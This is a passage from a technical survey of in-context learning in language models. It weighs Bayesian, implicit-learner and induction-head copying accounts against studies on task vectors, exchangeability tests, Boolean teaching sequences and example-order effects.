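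Bigelow and colleagues interpret these switches as model selection, in which the network uses only the most probable hypothesis, as opposed to model averaging, in which every hypothesis contributes in proportion to its probability. They support this with a toy case in which selection produces a jump and averaging produces a gradual climb. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of one half and the pattern gives it a probability of 1, so each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds, as in the table. But their toy case starts from prior odds of 1 to 3, so the probability of the pattern rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73% over the next three flips, and the curve begins on the steep part of the sigmoid. From prior odds of 1 to 999, averaging would also give a long flat stretch and then a sharp rise, so the shape of the curves doesn't favour selection over averaging.

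They also describe a compromise that raises the posterior probabilities to a power τ and rescales them. With two hypotheses, this multiplies the log odds by τ. If τ is 3, the toy learner behaves exactly like an averager with prior odds of 1 to 27 and flips that each multiply the odds by eight. Telling the two learners apart would require independent measures of the prior and of the evidence in each flip.

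Bigelow and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that a long repetitive list makes the model stop following its instructions and carry on repeating. They added alternating heads and tails after the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. On most of the questions, GPT-3.5 still gave a high probability to returning to the answer, even after hundreds of tokens. Repetition alone evidently isn't enough to make the model continue the list, though the model could still be copying when the task calls for a list of flips.

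When asked for random flips, GPT-3.5 also departed from a fair coin by avoiding long runs, as people do when they commit the gambler's fallacy. A simple rule that compensates for the last five flips reproduced part of this bias. Anyone who models GPT-3.5 as choosing between "random" and "patterned" needs to account for how its "random" flips differ from a fair coin's.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

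Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the sigmoid into a formula that they could fit to data. One of their tasks uses sentences from financial news whose labels (positive, neutral and negative) have swapped meanings. A model starts with strong odds in favour of the usual meanings, and each example is evidence for the swapped ones. Their formula is

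log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount on later examples.

The discount comes from earlier findings that a model's loss on the Nth example approaches its floor as a power law, A/N^α. Adding these amounts over N examples gives roughly AN^(1−α)/(1−α). When α is 0, every example counts equally and the formula matches the table above. When α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N. With the same prior odds of 1 to 999 and γ = 0.69, the model would reach 3% after 25 examples, 51% after 100 and 97% after 225. The simplest Bayesian learner, by contrast, counts the hundredth independent example as much as the first. The discount is included to match how language models behave and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

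The formula also covers activation steering, adding a vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The researchers computed the vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If steering changes the prior, it should add a constant to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. In the example in the table, adding 3.47 would cut the number of examples needed for a switch from ten to five.

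They fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B and compared the formula's predictions with data they had not used to fit it. The average correlation was 0.98 across five sets of yes-or-no questions in which the example answers fit a particular persona. It was 0.96 on the swapped labels, although the switch took many more examples, and 0.87 for personality traits that the model already tended to display.

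These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. The formula has four adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to data covering the same range of example counts as the test data. They held out only certain steering strengths, so they tested how well the formula fills in missing strengths, not how well it extends to longer prompts. They also fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples. A smooth average can hide abrupt switches at different points in individual prompts, as Bigelow and colleagues had warned about learning curves in general. The steering result is more distinctive than the S-shape, because many processes produce S-shaped curves, but few would be expected to make the effects of steering and examples add in log odds. The effects added only under moderate steering, and with very large steering vectors the model's answers were no better than chance.

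### What random labels leave intact

The same arithmetic helps to explain why random labels barely hurt a model's performance, as described in the first section. Min and colleagues reported that result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), and also found that using even random English words as labels worked much better than using no labels.

On Xie and colleagues' account, inputs and format are evidence about the concept, and randomising the labels leaves that evidence in place. The random labels largely cancel out. Suppose a task has two labels and the odds of the "swapped" hypothesis start at 1 to 999. Each swapped label doubles those odds and each normal label halves them. Random labels include about as many swapped labels as normal ones, so the odds stay near 1 to 999 and the model keeps answering normally. Twenty consistently swapped labels raise the odds to about 1,050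 to 1. A Bayesian learner can therefore answer normally when labels are random and still follow swapped ones.

A model that never used the labels would also pass the random-label test, but it could not follow swapped labels, whereas Wei and colleagues' large models could. The results on financial sentences show that a model can learn a new mapping from enough examples. Min and colleagues' result is best understood as a finding about short prompts and familiar tasks, where the model relies mostly on its prior.

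### A task in a single vector

If a prompt selects a task, the network might record the selection somewhere. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a candidate. A typical prompt of theirs pairs "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", and ends on "Corn" and an arrow. The model should answer "Yellow". They extracted and reused the task in three steps:

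1. They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", so that the network could not prepare an answer about corn.
2. They ran the model and copied the vector at the final arrow from a middle layer.
3. They ran the model on "Corn" and an arrow, without any examples, and overwrote the arrow's vector at the same layer with the copy.

The copied vector was then the model's only source of information about the examples. Across 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, the model kept around 80–90% of its normal accuracy. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

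Hendel and colleagues also tested a vector that conflicted with the prompt. With examples that asked for the last item of a list, the model was right 95% of the time. When they kept those examples but inserted the vector for "first item", the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The vector evidently has a strong effect on the answer, at least in tasks whose outputs are a single token. Whether more complex tasks fit into one vector is an open question.

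This evidence supports stored tasks less strongly than it first appears to. Hendel and colleagues describe the vector as the parameters of a function that the rest of the network applies to the query. The fitted weight w of a linear rule would also match that description, so the experiment is compatible with an implicit predictor. Tasks that depend on knowledge are harder to explain by fitting. Examples that pair France with Paris don't give the capital of Kenya, so the vector has to cause later layers to retrieve that fact from the model's weights.

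Todd and colleagues support this reading in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They conclude that such vectors refer to functions and don't merely shift the output towards certain words. Adding a vector at a late layer had almost no effect, as expected if the layers after it have to carry out the task.

Later work complicates this view. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if the model performs about as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors also appear in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, and conjectures that each vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector is closer to the weighted sums of linear attention than to an entry in a stored list of tasks.

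### The test of order

A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many flips are heads. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a hidden distribution and then drawn each item from it independently. A predictor that treats its examples as exchangeable therefore makes the same predictions as some Bayesian learner, whatever its internal computation. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) stresses that the theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer's own probabilities are exchangeable.

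Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. When a model generates several further items and then predicts the next one, its prediction, averaged over everything it might have generated, should equal the one it would have made at the start, because its own output contains no new information about the world.

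The tally from the three-bit puzzle has this property. After a single 1, it predicts another 1 with probability 2/3. If it then generates a 1, its estimate rises to 3/4, and if it generates a 0, the estimate falls to 1/2. The average new estimate is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. The tally is an exact Bayesian learner for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A learner that moved from 2/3 to 0.9 after a 1 and to 0.5 after a 0 would average 0.77, so its own output would have made it more confident.

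Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, 50 coin flips and let them generate more. Most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100 flips. The models did worse on numbers from a bell curve, where every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

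The failures over long runs are the weakest part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues point out, the chance of an error grows with the length of the run. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They also suggest that training to follow instructions may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at the coin task than GPT-3. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the milder claim that Bayesian behaviour is only approximate when models generate at length. The failures on numbers and medical texts came from fairly short runs, so they are harder to attribute to length.

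A defender of the Bayesian account can also say that the test assumes the wrong hypotheses. Human-written lists of "random" flips avoid long runs, so an ideal predictor of human text would expect later flips to depend on earlier ones, and would fail the test. The documents in the theory of Xie and colleagues aren't exchangeable either, and in their experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. This reply is fair, but it makes the account much harder to refute, because almost any effect of order would be consistent with some set of hypotheses. The defender therefore has to specify the hypotheses beforehand.

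### Bayesian on average?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, concede that language models do not exactly match a Bayesian predictor, and measure the extra loss the models incur compared with one. Their theorem splits the average extra loss for a single ordering into the extra loss that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all orderings and a non-negative amount due to relying on one ordering.

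Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.5, and a model answers 0.4 for one ordering of the examples and 0.6 for another. The average of the two answers is exactly right. Each answer alone adds 0.03 bits to the expected loss, where one bit is the loss for giving a probability of one half to what happens. So a swing of 20 percentage points, which any user would notice, barely increases the loss.

After 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an extra loss of 0.020 bits, and the 14-billion-weight version had 0.011. These losses are small, but order could still have a substantial effect on individual predictions. The theorem doesn't show that the models are Bayesian either, because averaging never raises the expected loss of any predictor when order is irrelevant. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* gives a similar argument for squared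 error. The case that the models are Bayesian therefore has to rest on how close the measured predictions are.

With 256 symbols, even that closeness is weak evidence, since using the observed frequencies would give nearly the same predictions. Short prompts distinguish the two methods better. After four heads, a learner that uses raw frequencies gives tails a probability of zero, while a Bayesian still gives it some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that after four symbols, Qwen's order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency-based ones by 0.13 bits. The difference shrank to 0.007 bits after 16 symbols and vanished by 256. This is decent evidence for approximately Bayesian predictions in a very simple problem.

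They also traced much of the order effect to the way a transformer encodes positions. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, without changing the weights or the text, the variation between orderings fell about 21-fold, though the loss rose slightly. The same change badly damaged performance on a task in which the first example had a special role. Position is useful information in most text, so a language model that ignored it would perform poorly.

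Finally, Chlon and colleagues looked for the quantities a Bayesian would need to predict coin flips, which are the number of flips and the number of heads. A simple probe could read both from the activations almost perfectly. To check that the model uses these numbers, they inserted activations from a run with one count into a run with another. This restored 88% of the difference in the model's output, while random changes of similar size restored none, so the model does use something like a count when it predicts the next flip. But the tally also makes exact Bayesian predictions from a count alone, without representing any hypotheses about the coin.

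## The view that the model copies what followed before

According to the third account of in-context learning, a model finds earlier places that resemble the current one and predicts whatever came next there, without working out the rule behind the prompt.

Text is repetitive enough for copying to work well. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context, so training heavily rewards copying. The account is also based on a mechanism researchers found inside trained language models, though these were small. It is most convincing for small models and repetitive text, and least convincing when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

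### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt has six tokens, "Ann met Bob . Then Ann".

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head reads the position just before each token and adds a copy of what it finds there. The vector for "met" now also contains a mark for "Ann".
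2. In the later layer, an induction head at the final "Ann" compares that token with the marks. Only the mark at "met" matches.
3. The induction head copies "met" to the final position, which makes "met" the likelier next token.

If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the induction head divides its attention as follows:

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Share of attention |
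|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | met | Ann | 4 | 0.916 |
| 3 | Bob | met | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | . | Bob | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Then | . | 0 | 0.017 |
| 6 | Ann | Then | 0 | 0.017 |

A single layer can't do this, because without the marks a head could find the earlier "Ann" but would then copy "Ann" instead of "met". The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it doesn't rely on memorised phrases.

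### A sudden improvement during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

The gap in loss between early and late tokens stayed below 0.15 for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it remained, almost regardless of the model's size. A gap of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. In models with one layer, which can't form induction heads, the gap never grew much.

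The models' mistakes were also evidence of copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then. The new mistake is stronger evidence than the improvement, since many kinds of learning would improve a prediction but few would cause this error.

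Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence, two of them from interventions on the models. In one, they changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the other, they ablated individual heads and found that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs depended on induction heads.

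The evidence is weaker for larger models. In small models with MLPs, ablating induction heads still reduced in-context learning, but MLPs and attention can interact, so it is hard to say how much the heads contribute by themselves. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and sometimes only 15 snapshots from training. They described their evidence about large models as correlational. They also pointed out that the heads and the improvement in in-context learning could have a common cause, because once a model learns to use one layer's output in another, it can form induction heads and many other mechanisms at the same time.

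### Counting what came next

Copying is harder when a token has been followed by several different tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence had new random probabilities, so a small transformer had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

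The best estimate of the probability that token j follows token i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k),

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times any token has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. Take the sequence A B A A B A B A. B has followed A three times and A has followed A once, so the estimate for B is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. An induction head gets close to this without any new machinery. Four positions carry a mark for A, and a head that attends to them equally outputs an average that is three quarters B. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. They proved that a two-layer transformer can compute such counts, and the attention patterns of their trained models matched the construction.

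The models reached this solution in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability, which is 0.5 for B in the example. They then predicted each token according to its overall frequency, which gives 3/8 for B. After a long plateau, they switched quickly to counting transitions.

The frequency stage seems to delay the final one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned to count transitions much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In a simplified model, they traced the delay to the order in which the layers learn. Early gradients push the second layer towards matching tokens, but they do little to push the first layer towards attending to the previous token until the second layer has improved. Models trained on sequences where the next token depends on the previous two went through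 an additional stage.

These results make the three accounts harder to tell apart. The formula is also the exact Bayesian prediction if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and the counts estimate the hidden probabilities that generated the sequence. So on a Markov chain, a model that tracks the prompt's history well has also recovered the structure that generated it. Hidden graphs are a harder test, and researchers have ablated induction heads in that setting too.

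### Formal tasks and simple classifiers

A model that only tracks regularities in its prompt should do worse when the question differs from the examples. De Wynter (*Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, 2025) tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks included checking whether a binary string has an even number of zeros (parity), whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a series of moves solves a maze. Prompts contained 0 to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Five per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

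Accuracy rose with more examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100. With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, 63% at checking maze solutions, and 16% at calculating a vending machine's final balance. Accuracy generally fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples, and it fell about three times as steeply with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning as with most others. Replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a genuine but fragile form of learning that relies more on statistical features of the prompt than on relations within the data.

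For five tasks, de Wynter also trained simple classifiers and reported the best one:

| Task | Average across models, best prompt | Best single model | Best simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 80% | 90% | 95% (small neural network) |
| Pattern matching | 94% | 96% | 87% (nearest neighbours) |
| Reversal | 61% | 77% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Stack operations | 73% | 92% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
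| Vending machine, checking a balance | 81% | 94% | 84% (decision tree) |

The classifiers beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100. The comparison with nearest neighbours is the most relevant here, because that method copies the labels of the most similar examples. Nearest neighbours was the strongest classifier on three tasks, and the best language model outperformed it on all three. This is some evidence against simple copying, though many of the best prompts also described the task, so the models may have relied on the description. The results come from older models. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and expects them to do better.

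### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

If a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and then ends on Egypt, a capable model answers "Cairo", even though the word doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, and tested whether they depend on learning to copy.

In one study, researchers trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one of them, training ignored the loss on every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair of tokens. This model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example had the same answer as the question, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Part of the ordinary model's accuracy had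 evidently come from copying answers from the examples.

Both models learned the abstractive tasks at about the same point in training. The scores are low, the main comparison uses one training run per model, and some copying remained. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that copying accounts for most in-context learning. It also casts doubt on Olsson and colleagues' measure. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the gap between early and late tokens using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed the sudden improvement.

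Ablations in larger models had seemed to support the copying view. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near chance, and the examples in the prompt lost most of their benefit on language tasks.

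Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, offer the explanation that the two groups of researchers had been measuring different abilities under the same name. Some induction heads also act as function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. To separate the two kinds, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads of each kind while sparing the top heads of the other, in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Ablating induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights. Ablating function-vector heads hurt it substantially. Induction heads generally mattered more for the gap between early and late tokens.

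Copying may still help models develop function-vector heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's data, many of these heads began as induction heads during training, and none changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads also remain important when the answer repeats part of the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences, while ablating random heads did little. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer designs, where function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks and induction heads more for predicting tokens late in a text.

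### Copying meanings

Defenders of the copying view can reply that a match doesn't have to be exact. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models find something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token, then predict something similar to what followed that earlier match.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a possible example of a head that matches lines by category, found in a 13-billion-parameter model. The prompt consisted of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. The same head also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition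 of an induction head.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word. Ablating these heads impaired translation but did not affect the copying of nonsense. When they instead ablated 32 token-level induction heads in Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

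Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the language of the answer changed but not its meaning. Translation therefore seems to combine a copied meaning with a separate signal about the task.

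This extends copying well beyond repeated tokens, but it doesn't fully explain "Cairo". The meaning of "Cairo" isn't in the prompt either, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. If copying includes copying the relation "capital of" from the examples, it is hard to distinguish from inferring the task. The copying view remains testable only if its proponents specify in advance which features count as a match.

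### How Gemma combines its examples

One version of the softer view predicts that a model will attend most to the examples whose inputs resemble the question. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this prediction in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks that included capital cities and past tenses. They cut the connection between two positions by replacing the information passed from one to the other with activations from a prompt of random words.

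They first tested the simplest route, in which information flows from each example's input to its output, and the final position combines the outputs. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capital cities and capitalisation. Adding connections between examples, mostly neighbouring ones, brought every task to at least 90% of normal accuracy with ten examples. The model thus works in two steps. In lower layers, information flows from earlier examples to later ones, chiefly about what kinds of inputs and outputs to expect. In higher layers, the final position combines the results.

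The first step matters most when examples are ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past tense, so they fit both copying and forming the past tense. When seven of the ten examples were such verbs, the full model scored 95%. Removing the connections between examples lowered accuracy to 56%, and most of the errors were copies. Restoring a larger set of these connections raised accuracy to about 90%. The improvement came from the three unambiguous verbs, whose representations changed in the presence of the ambiguous verbs and overrode their effect. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the unambiguous verbs' representations with ones from a prompt that had no ambiguous verbs, accuracy dropped sharply.

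To test the prediction about similarity, they replaced the keys or queries used for pooling with ones from other prompts for the same task. Attention could no longer depend on how closely an example resembled the question, yet accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. This is evidence against soft copying in these cases. It is also evidence that the regression construction by von Oswald and colleagues, which weights each example by the dot product of its input with the query, does not apply directly.

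When Bakalova and colleagues removed the information about the task, the model often fell back on copying the question or another word from the prompt. They also allow that induction may play a limited role, because the final position may locate the examples' outputs by matching the separator before each one. Even then, the model would still have to work out the answer from those outputs.

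## Whether one decisive example can settle the matter

In the three-bit puzzle, the second example was decisive because it ruled out all but one of the remaining rules. Decisive examples help compare the three views of in-context learning, because they should have a large effect on a learner that eliminates hypotheses, but perhaps hardly any on one that makes small adjustments to a predictor or copies labels.

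Small transformers can learn from decisive examples, though mostly when their training has given them practice at this. Large language models tend to abandon what they learned in training only gradually when a prompt contradicts it. The little evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning changes this is not encouraging.

### Decisive examples and contradictions

The more reliable a Bayesian learner takes the labels to be, the more one example can change its beliefs. Suppose only hypotheses A and B remain, at odds of 1 to 999, and an example fits A but contradicts B. If the learner assumes labels are never wrong, A's probability rises from 0.1% to 100%. If it assumes 5% of labels are wrong, the example multiplies A's odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises A's probability to only 1.9%.

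An implicit predictor can also change its prediction sharply after one example. One gradient step removes only part of the error, but least squares on noiseless data removes all of it once the examples determine the weights, which takes eight independent examples if there are eight unknown weights. A copier's prediction changes only if the query resembles the new example.

The learners also differ in how they handle a contradiction. Suppose a third example in the puzzle gives (1,0,1) the label 0. Its first bit is 1, so no single-bit rule fits all three examples. The table shows each learner's answer to the query (0,1,0) before and after this example. The "weigher" is a Bayesian learner that assigns probabilities to the three rules and assumes 5% of labels are wrong.

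| Learner | After two examples | After the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict eliminator | 0 | No rule left |
| Weigher | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Linear learner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copier | 1 | 1 |

The weigher's answer rises because the first-bit and second-bit rules now have one error each. The linear learner lowers its first weight from 0.75 to 0.375, but its answer to the query depends only on the second weight, which doesn't change. Old evidence can also continue to affect trained transformers. In the experiment by Rød and colleagues, linear examples kept distorting predictions after the prompt switched to quadratic ones.

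### Boolean functions and teaching sequences

The most direct test comes from Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*. They trained transformers from scratch on Boolean functions, which turn a row of bits into a 0 or a 1. Each training sequence used a newly drawn function, and the model had to predict every label from the examples before it. These were the main classes:

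- Conjunctions output 1 if every condition on a list holds, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0". Disjunctions output 1 if at least one condition holds.
- 3-term DNFs output 1 if at least one of three conjunctions does. 3-clause CNFs output 1 if all of three disjunctions do.
- Majority, threshold and halfspace functions compare a sum of bits, sometimes weighted, with a cut-off.
- Parities output 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. In a sparse parity, only a few bits are relevant.

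The next table shows accuracy on the last input of a sequence when the examples were random. The feedforward network is a simple network without attention that learned each function separately, by gradient descent on the same number of examples.

| Class | Examples seen | Transformer | Feedforward network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 28 bits | 69 | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
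| 3-term DNFs, 28 bits | 99 | 95.2% | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Majority, 28 bits | 99 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 67.8% |
| Thresholds, 28 bits | 69 | 85.3% | 89.6% | 77.1% |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 139 | 53.7% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 20 | 139 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 55.3% |

The transformer failed on sparse parities even though the examples contained more than enough information to identify the correct one. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. With 2 relevant bits out of 10, there are 45 candidates, and after ten random examples the chance that any wrong one survives is below 5%. The transformer was given 139 examples and still did little better than guessing.

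Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't fully explain the failure, but they found that transformers generally did worse on classes whose functions correlate little with one another. A conjunction with one wrong condition still gets many answers right, while a parity with one wrong bit does no better than chance and so offers no partial success to build on.

They then replaced the opening examples with a teaching sequence, a set of examples that fits only one function in the class. They always used the shortest one. Take a conjunction on five bits that requires bit 1 to be 1 and bit 3 to be 0. Its teaching sequence has four examples:

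| Input | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 1 | Bits 2, 4 and 5 don't have to be 1 |
| 11011 | 1 | Bits 2, 4 and 5 don't have to be 0 |
| 00000 | 0 | Bit 1 has to be 1 |
| 10100 | 0 | Bit 3 has to be 0 |

Before the last example, two rules are possible, one with the condition on bit 3 and one without it, so the last example is decisive. In general, a conjunction with k conditions needs k + 2 examples, and a 3-term DNF with l conditions in total needs l + 3. A sparse parity needs one example for each relevant bit, with that bit set to 1 and all the others set to 0.

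After training on such sequences, transformers scored close to 100% immediately after the teaching sequence on all five classes tested: conjunctions, disjunctions, DNFs, CNFs and sparse parities. For DNFs, accuracy rose from 95.2% after 99 random examples to nearly 100% after about 20 chosen ones, an estimate based on the average length of the functions. For sparse parities, it rose from about chance to nearly 100% after as many examples as there were relevant bits. A feedforward network trained by gradient descent on conjunctions needed many further examples after the teaching sequence, which is evidence that the transformers weren't doing anything like ordinary gradient descent on a small network.

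It is less clear that the models were eliminating hypotheses. In the parity sequences, each input marks one relevant bit and the label is always 1, so a model can collect the marked bits without considering rival functions. The other sequences also follow a fixed recipe, which a model could learn to decode. Success after a teaching sequence shows that the model extracts the answer from very few examples, but elimination is only one way to do that.

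### A habit from training

Bhattamishra and colleagues also swapped the training and test conditions, but only for conjunctions. Models trained on random examples couldn't exploit a teaching sequence and needed more examples before they predicted accurately. Models trained on teaching sequences did poorly on random examples. A model trained on an equal mixture did nearly as well as possible on both.

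Elimination depends only on which hypotheses fit the examples, so a transformer that had learned to eliminate conjunctions would have used a teaching sequence the first time it was given one. The mixed model succeeded, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure. Transformers seem to learn to update decisively when their training rewards it.

But the failure of a model trained only on teaching sequences is weaker evidence than the other. Its training justifies treating the opening examples as carefully chosen, and even an ideal Bayesian with that assumption would go wrong on random ones. The other models' failure on teaching sequences is harder to explain this way, though unfamiliar inputs may be part of the problem. The irrelevant bits in teaching inputs are all 0 or all 1, which almost never happens at random with 28 bits.

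A later experiment suggests that the habit can transfer. Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, listed the candidate functions in the prompt, with the label each one gives to every possible input. They trained transformers on random examples, both to predict labels and to name the function that produced them. They then tested the transformers with only the smallest set of examples that identified the function, repeating some to fill the prompt.

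The transformers identified the right function almost 100% of the time when the list was new but its individual functions had appeared in training. With functions that never occurred in training, accuracy was about 80–90%. The LSTM and a similar recurrent network, the GRU, scored 12.5%, the rate expected from random guessing among eight candidates. The list also improved ordinary prediction. After three examples, accuracy was about 95% with the list and 80% without it.

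So a transformer doesn't always need practice on teaching sequences to use one. But this case was much easier, because the model could compare each example with a short written list of candidates, while a 28-bit conjunction is one of more than 22 trillion possibilities. The training also rewarded naming the remaining candidate, which is very close to rewarding elimination.

Language models get no such targeted practice. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B random examples of conjunctions and majority functions. On inputs of up to seven bits, all three models did at least as well as nearest neighbours. The researchers drew no conclusion about how the models do this, and left open whether language models can benefit from more informative examples.

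### The order of the examples

A learner that strictly eliminates hypotheses is left with the same ones whatever the order of the examples, so order effects are a simple check on whether a model is eliminating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten sets of examples per task, each in ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points across orders and 2.25 points across sets, so reordering the examples mattered almost as much as replacing them. For GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, the standard deviation was larger across orders (2.34 points) than across sets (1.98).

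These effects are modest compared with early results on GPT-3, where, according to Li and colleagues, order alone could change accuracy by tens of points. Longer prompts don't remove them. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to sort banking queries into 77 categories. Accuracy varied by 2–3% across ten random orders. It improved up to about 50–70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900–5,400 in total, and then levelled off. The larger Llama-3.3-70B got worse with the longest prompts.

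The long climb is not in itself evidence against elimination, because no single query defines a category such as "lost card". It does mean that many practical tasks may have no decisive example.

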